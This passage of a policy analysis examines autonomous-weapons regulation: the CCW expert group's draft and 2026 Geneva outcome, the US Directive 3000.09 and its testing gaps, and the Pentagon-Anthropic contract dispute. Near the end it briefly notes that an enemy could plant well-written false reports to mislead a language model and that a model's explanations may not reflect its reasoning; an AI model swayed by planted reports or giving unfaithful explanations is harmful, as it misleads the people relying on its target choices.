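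Being unable to stop a weapon therefore does not excuse the person who launched it, as long as investigators can find out what that person knew and what the weapon did. If a drone keeps no record, a careless launch can look like an unforeseeable accident.

### The expert group's draft

Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose protocols include the 1996 limits on mines. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's members had to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could discuss the content without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

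The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 covers most of the limits that matter for a weapon without a link to its operator. The table summarises these limits.

| Subject | Draft rule | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law | Whether it must continue after launch |
| Predictability | Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | How reliable the prediction must be |
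| Targets | States should limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" | Which objects qualify |
| Duration | States should limit or otherwise restrict it | Minutes, hours or months |
| Area | States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | How large |
| Engagements | States should limit how many the weapon can carry out on its own | How many |
| Switching off | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" include a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism | How quickly, and how often the mechanism may fail |

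Because of the "and/or" in the last row, a weapon that nobody can switch off would meet that provision if it had a timer. The draft therefore doesn't ban out-of-the-loop weapons, but it calls for states to limit what these weapons can do before they stop working.

The draft is also vague about when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise it beforehand. The term "context-appropriate" lets states give either answer. It suits a treaty that covers both ship guns and search drones, but it also lets each army decide that its own context requires very little control.

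### Changes in 2026

The group revised the draft several times in 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July version, which required weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way. That version also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and for traceability and explainability, which could help investigators work out why a weapon attacked.

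Predictability and reliability are different qualities. Wood's anti-tank weapon is predictable, because a careful crew knows that it will attack bulldozers. A weapon that makes a mistake at random in one encounter in 10,000 is more reliable, but nobody can tell which encounter. A weapon without a link needs both qualities, because its crew can plan only for the mistakes they expect, and nobody can stop the others.

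On 3 September the chair deleted a draft paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Under the December version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

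The next day the chair clarified that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function, according to another United Nations transcript. The definition would therefore cover the Mini Harpy even when a person approved each attack. The chair also gave "specific group of targets" much the same meaning as it has in the American directive, which is a group that people have themselves picked out. This prevents a state from avoiding the rules by describing "all enemy radars" as a group that its commander selected.

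Turkey stated for the record that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. If other states share this narrower understanding, a commander's decisions before launch could be enough to meet the text's requirement for human control.

The group adopted its report by consensus later that day. The chair called it a "monumental result" when presenting it the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

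### No number to test against

The December draft sets no measurable performance standard, such as a maximum rate of false engagements, a required number of trials, or a baseline based on soldiers' performance. The July draft, as the Red Cross describes it, went further by requiring adequate reliability, which is not a numerical standard. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions measures to reduce risk and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects, but no error rate.

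One army could therefore accept a false engagement in 1 percent of encounters and another in 0.01 percent. Both could call their weapons adequate, and an outsider could not show that either had broken the rule.

There are good reasons not to put a single error rate in a treaty. The right rate for a gun that shoots down missiles over the sea would be unsuitable for a drone over a town, and diplomats could not easily revise the number as technology improved. But a treaty could require each state to set a limit for each weapon and use, test against it, and keep the results for review. The limits on duration, area and number of engagements are easier to check, because an investigator with a launch record can see whether a drone searched for 20 minutes or three hours. The 1996 mine rules show that CCW members can agree on figures when they want to.

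### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants binding rules and supports the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In its August paper, it also asked states to add its two limits on targets, which the July draft lacked.

The first, the ban on targeting people, would cover any autonomous weapon that people can trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks. It also fears that criminals and terrorists would obtain them, and that police would use them although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary.

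The other restriction, to objects that are military by nature, is needed because other objects can change their status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to normal service. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, but a weapon that nobody can update may still treat it as a target afterwards. A tank is unlikely to change its status in this way. An earlier version of the draft included such a restriction, but it was missing by July.

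This restriction would solve much of the problem of cancelling attacks, because it excludes the targets whose status changes most easily. It would rule out using software to look for a target at a petrol station, as the Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. It would still allow an attack on a radar on an apartment roof, so a commander would also need to limit the area of the attack and know who was currently in it.

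Both additions make testing easier, though neither specifies an error rate. An army would no longer have to measure how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers, because it could not use the weapon to target soldiers. It would still have to show that the weapon does not attack civilian vehicles such as tractors.

### The Geneva conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

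Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording weakened overnight on 20–21 November. At about 2 a.m., the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist reports that the expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted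 that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Both descriptions are defensible. States now have a mandate to draft something, which they lacked before, but the mandate does not guarantee that the result will be binding or prohibit anything.

In September, Russia had said that existing law applied in full to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, which is close to Arkin's argument.

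The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument or restrict legitimate research and industry. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

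Supporters of a treaty, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, argued that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Austria had warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. A Brazilian diplomat said several supporters softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

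Russia is right that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But Article 57 does not specify how long a weapon may search after its crew can no longer cancel the attack, or how much the crew must know beforehand. If each state decides these questions for itself, an army that wants to launch three-hour drones over busy roads can conclude that its own precautions are enough.

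China's position was less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their basic characteristics. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started operating, which describes an out-of-the-loop weapon. But the list also included indiscriminate killing and the ability to learn beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, a Harpy would be allowed, because it does not learn.

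In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover conventional missiles or drones. A commitment to control the decision to use a weapon also would not necessarily require anyone to be able to stop the weapon afterwards.

Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty now have to pursue it outside the CCW, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. They could then agree on limits for search times and error rates without Russian or American consent. Those limits would bind only the states that joined, and members could leave when they felt threatened, as some have left the mine ban.

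## The United States directive on autonomous weapons and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States opposed binding rules in Geneva, but it has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023, sets out the requirements such a weapon must meet before American forces may use it. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it.

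The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available to the public. Congress may know more, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

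### What a weapon has to pass

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". All of this judgment can come before launch, so nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each target. Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and then leave it to operate alone.

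The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone that searches for hours, but it gives reviewers no measurable standard. One official might want the commander to have seen the search area within the past ten minutes, another might accept photographs from the day before, and both could call their view appropriate.

The testing requirements are more concrete. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, which is a much harder test than flying at a lone vehicle on a range. The Department of Defense's definition of failure covers failures caused by jamming, decoys, false signals and situations that nobody anticipated, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a mistaken attack as the enemy's fault.

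Testing also has to continue after the weapon is fielded. The armed service that owns it must watch for changes in the software or the battlefield that call for new tests. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures become substantially different, the weapon needs a new senior review. That is a sensible answer to distribution shift, but under the word "substantially", many small changes could add up without triggering a review. For example, if each monthly update raised the rate of false engagements by a tenth, the rate would more than triple after twelve updates (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1).

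The limits on time and area depend on the commander too. The weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and the directive sets no maximum for either. A three-hour search over busy roads would meet this test if the commander had intended it. But the reviewers also have to check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

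The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting targets that no operator had chosen if it lost its communications link. The 2023 version has only the general requirement that a weapon end an engagement or ask for input if it cannot stay within its limits. Dropping the specific rule made a limited difference, because senior officials could already approve weapons that fell outside it. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval.

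The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for testing to a standard that reflects how much damage a mistake could do. A reviewer who wanted 299 trials without a mistake and one who wanted 2,995 could both claim to be applying it. The directive also does not require comparing the weapon's error rate with that of soldiers, so a weapon could pass while making more mistakes than the people it replaced.

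The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department evidently expected someone to choose numbers. But the directive does not specify the thresholds or require anyone to publish them.

### Where nobody has to be able to intervene

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. None of the approval criteria requires an operator to be able to stop the weapon after launch.

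| Weapon | Must an operator be able to stop it? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches for targets without a link | No | Twice, unless waived |
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at a target an operator selected | No | None |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed ship against incoming weapons | Yes | None |
| Mine | No | The directive does not apply |

The first row is in some tension with the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. One of them calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The June memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link. A strict reader could conclude that the drone fails, but a more lenient reader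 could count grounding the other drones after a bad attack as control of the system, though that would not help the people the first drone hit.

The exemption for fire-and-forget missiles depends on how carefully soldiers use them. Those that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

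That probability depends mainly on the size of the area the seeker covers. Suppose other vehicles are scattered at random, averaging one per ten square kilometres. A seeker that covers one square kilometre has about a 90 percent chance of detecting none of them, while one that covers ten has about a 37 percent chance. Crews could follow the best available procedures with either missile, and the directive sets no minimum probability below which the second would count as an autonomous weapon and need senior review.

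Supervised defences are exempt if they attack "materiel" to stop attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods. But materiel can have people inside, as when a Patriot killed two airmen after its computer misclassified their Tornado jet as a missile. A new weapon with the same job as Patriot could nonetheless qualify for this exemption. It would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements and follow the rules for ordinary weapons purchases.

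A further exemption, for supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels, is harder to defend. Arkin's best argument for robots was that an army can accept losing one, so the robot can wait in doubtful cases. A weapon that fires quickly to save an unmanned boat gives up that advantage, and a mistake could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing requirements, in cases of "urgent military need". Since the defense act for 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, so a weapon could be used throughout a short war before the notice was due. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

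### A review with no public results

Shortly before the 2023 revision, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The procedure may have deterred risky projects, or the services may have kept to exempt weapons.

The revision did little to increase openness. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process. Congress now receives annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as the law requires until the end of 2029. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon or what evidence satisfied them.

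Critics disagree about how strict the policy is. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and security concerns, while Deveraux describes it as highly restrictive. Both are partly right, because the procedure is demanding but any weapon might pass it. When the Pentagon published the revision, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

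The reviewers are also all insiders. The working group that advises the senior officials may include only federal employees and serving members of the military. Insiders can see classified evidence that an outside expert might not, but they work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest thing to an independent examiner in the directive. This office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and sets rules for collecting data once a weapon is in service. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying a review had found redundant functions.

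The services run most tests themselves, so a smaller office does not by itself prove that testing got worse. But the services also want their weapons approved, and with half the staff, the office has to examine fewer programmes or spend less time on each. Meanwhile, software updates and constantly changing countermeasures are increasing the number of tests it should check.

Good testing need not delay new weapons. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the aim was to help troops get new weapons sooner. Testers who join a project early can find a flaw while it is still cheap to fix. The Army's own tests revealed a fault in Patriot, but the Army fielded the system without fixing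 it.

The same auditors published a less encouraging report in October 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials told the auditors that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Reading the directive is therefore not enough to learn how the Pentagon builds its weapons, although this gap does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

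Hegseth has meanwhile pushed for faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was developing so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, which was meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

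There are good reasons to approve anti-drone weapons quickly. An attack drone has nobody aboard, it may arrive with dozens of others, and a base without defences may lose people while it waits for approval. Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway if an operator supervised them. That makes the ordinary approval process more important, because it may be the only stage at which someone checks how often the weapon mistakes a light aircraft or a medical helicopter for a drone. Around an American airport, friendly flights could outnumber hostile drones by far more than friendly flights outnumbered missiles in Iraq.

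On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to start work by 1 October 2027.

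Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Vincent also reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of robotic weapons. A single headquarters could gather launch records that are now scattered, notice repeated failures and correct them across the force. But its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons, so its leaders might see a failed test mainly as a delay.

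The directive applies to every part of the department, so it would apply to the new command. It makes the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command is to buy its own weapons, the updated directive should explicitly give it the same duties.

Senator Ruben Gallego raised concerns about a hurried rewrite of the directive in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing, or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The June memorandum does not order any of these changes to the directive. It calls for "rigorous" testing, asks for standard test methods within 120 days, and includes plans for an AI test range. It also directs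 agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Whether that conflicts with rigorous testing depends on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

### Controlling the launch or the last five seconds

Deveraux thinks the directive's main weakness is that it covers how the Pentagon develops autonomous weapons in much more detail than how commanders should use them. The proposed remedy has four parts:

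- **Certification.** The people who plan missions for these weapons or launch them would need special training and a formal qualification. One organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for the subject.
- **Authority.** A commander could launch after a qualified staff had completed the planning for a lawful attack. Deveraux would treat that planning as the "appropriate" human judgment, and warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily senior officers.
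- **Restrictions.** General rules could limit targets and situations, but a checklist would make the staff set most limits for the particular mission.
- **Accountability.** The military would have fixed procedures for reporting and investigating mistakes, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one it keeps for aviation.

This would improve the decision to launch, which is the only decision people can make when the weapon has no communications link. Qualified planners are more likely to know that a sensor confuses bulldozers with tanks. A local commander may also know that villagers use a track on market days, which a general hundreds of kilometres away might not. But letting lower-ranking officers launch will probably lead to more launches, and perhaps to more variation in how careful the officers are.

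The checklist would be more useful if staffs had to write down estimates that someone could check later. Suppose planners expect an average of 0.1 civilian vehicles in the search area per mission, or five over 50 missions. If investigators later find there were 20, the planners were far too optimistic, even if by luck no drone hit any of them. A checklist on which an officer only ticks "civilian risk considered" would not reveal the error.

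A drone that destroys itself without sending back video leaves investigators little evidence to enter in a mishap database, so Deveraux's fourth part depends on engineering as well as reporting rules. A drone with a communications link could transmit a short record before impact, or a second drone could film the attack.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring a five-second window for a human decision, with exclusions for time-critical defence. This rule would regulate what an operator can do after activation, which Deveraux wants policymakers to stop fixating on.

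An operator who sees the target seconds before the attack can decide using fresh information. In the earlier example of a quiet area with one farm track, the chance that no civilian vehicle had arrived fell to 22 percent three hours after the last look. A commander who approves the attack at launch cannot take account of vehicles that have arrived since the last look, whereas the operator can at least notice a bus.

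When the link works, a five-second delay would often matter little. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in that time, and one that can circle loses almost nothing by waiting. But an anti-ship missile at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres, which was the entire engagement in the Phalanx example. Without an exclusion for missile defence, the rule would prevent the ship from firing in time.

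But five seconds may be too short for the operator to judge a target. If judging takes fifteen seconds, as in the example of the twenty drones, the operator has to guess. If all twenty drones find targets in the same minute, even five seconds each adds up to 100 seconds of work. The Patriot crew had a minute and still shot down the Tornado, because the information on their screen was wrong. A minimum time would need to come with a limit on how many weapons one person supervises, and with information accurate enough to judge targets by.

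Read literally, a requirement for a decision window would also rule out any weapon that searches for targets after losing its link, unless one of the exclusions applied. Supporters might welcome that, but an army facing heavy jamming would have to give up such weapons or stretch the meaning of "time-critical". Deveraux's plan permits these weapons but offers no way to correct a launch decision when circumstances change. The Pentagon could combine the two proposals by requiring a decision window wherever a link was available and reserving Deveraux's procedure, with short limits on search time, for attacks where it was not.

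### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon must allow "any lawful use" of them. In his strategy memo, he accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions in its contract. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, these were safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

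Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic, including labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

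Even if the Pentagon did not want such weapons and Anthropic did not want to supply them, the two could not agree, partly because "human involvement" can mean very different things. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is always in the loop, a phrase the directive does not use. If launching a weapon is enough to put a person in the loop, the assurance holds even for a Harpy that hunts for radars on its own for two hours. Just Security has linked the dispute to this lack of agreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

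The other part of the dispute was about who should have the final say. The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Officers also know about threats and missions that a supplier may not be allowed to see, and soldiers could die if a company withdrew a system during a battle. The June memorandum responds to that fear by telling agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

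Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer often knows its product's weaknesses before the buyer does. A ladder maker can state a maximum load without usurping the customer's authority. Refusing in advance to sell a product for a particular purpose is also different from switching it off during a mission. And "any lawful use" does little to guarantee reliability, because the law of war specifies no acceptable error rate. The main American rules on testing autonomous weapons are in the directive, which the Pentagon can waive in part or rewrite. If it relaxed them, a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have no say over the result.

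Both arguments have limits. A company's judgment may reflect its engineering but also its politics or concern for its reputation, and another supplier with a worse model may be willing to take the contract. The Pentagon has promised to move quickly and would have to admit to a delay if it found a model unready.

Neither side publicly based its case on a measured rate of false engagements. Amodei drew on his company's experience with its models, which is relevant evidence, but "not reliable enough" is hard to check without a stated task and an acceptable error rate. Coordinating interceptors against unmanned drones over the sea is a much easier task for a model than picking out fighters in a town. The Pentagon could point to its legal reviews and testing rules, but these describe how it would decide whether a model was reliable. They do not show that anyone had tested Claude in a weapon and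 found it reliable.

Anthropic went to court, and the first rulings differed. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The litigation continued, but its main questions are whether the government had the legal power to treat a supplier this way and whether it was punishing the company for its views. Neither question depends on how often a language model would choose the wrong target, so a victory for either side would not settle the argument about reliability.

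### A language model is not a seeker

The dispute concerns general-purpose language models, which differ from the detectors in most of the weapons discussed so far. A detector such as YOLOv8 runs on a small computer inside the drone and does one narrow task, so testers can run it on thousands of images of tractors and count its mistakes.

A large language model can read intelligence reports, compare them with pictures, propose targets and write a plan. The most capable models usually run in data centres, so a drone that has lost its communications link could not use one, although smaller models can run on board. In the near term, large language models are more likely to influence an attack before launch than during flight, by helping to choose which building or vehicle the drone should look for.

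A language model may also accept a false report because it is well written, which is a different kind of mistake from a detector confusing two shapes. An enemy could exploit this weakness by planting misleading reports. Jang suspected a similar weakness with companies' accounts of car crashes. Asking the model to explain its choice only partly helps, because a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

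Evidence about one kind of software is therefore of little use in judging the other. Amodei's claim is no reason to distrust a radar seeker that has passed thousands of trials, nor does a good seeker justify trusting a language model with the target list. Suppose a model names the right building 98 percent of the time and the drone hits the building it was given 99 percent of the time. A test of the drone alone would show 99 percent success, but only about 97 percent of attacks would hit the right building (0.98 × 0.99).

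The directive concentrates on the second step. Software that suggests targets to an operator counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps the decision, so it needs no senior review. That is reasonable if the operator has time to check each suggestion, but much less so at the reported Maven rate of 80 targets an hour. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring it under the same testing rules as the drone. It would be hard to decide which other software to include, since a program that only translates intercepted messages can also put the wrong house on a target list.

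The June memorandum's ban on unapproved changes could help testers. Companies update language models often, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. If the supplier cannot change the model without approval, the army can keep using the version it tested. But a correction to a dangerous fault may also have to wait for approval.

The defence act for 2026 separately requires a Pentagon team to produce a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major AI systems by January 2028. The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to begin work three months before those assessments are due. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds, and that "major" means a system with at least 500 users a year. A targeting model that only 50 planners use could therefore fall outside the requirement, even if they launch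 many weapons with it.
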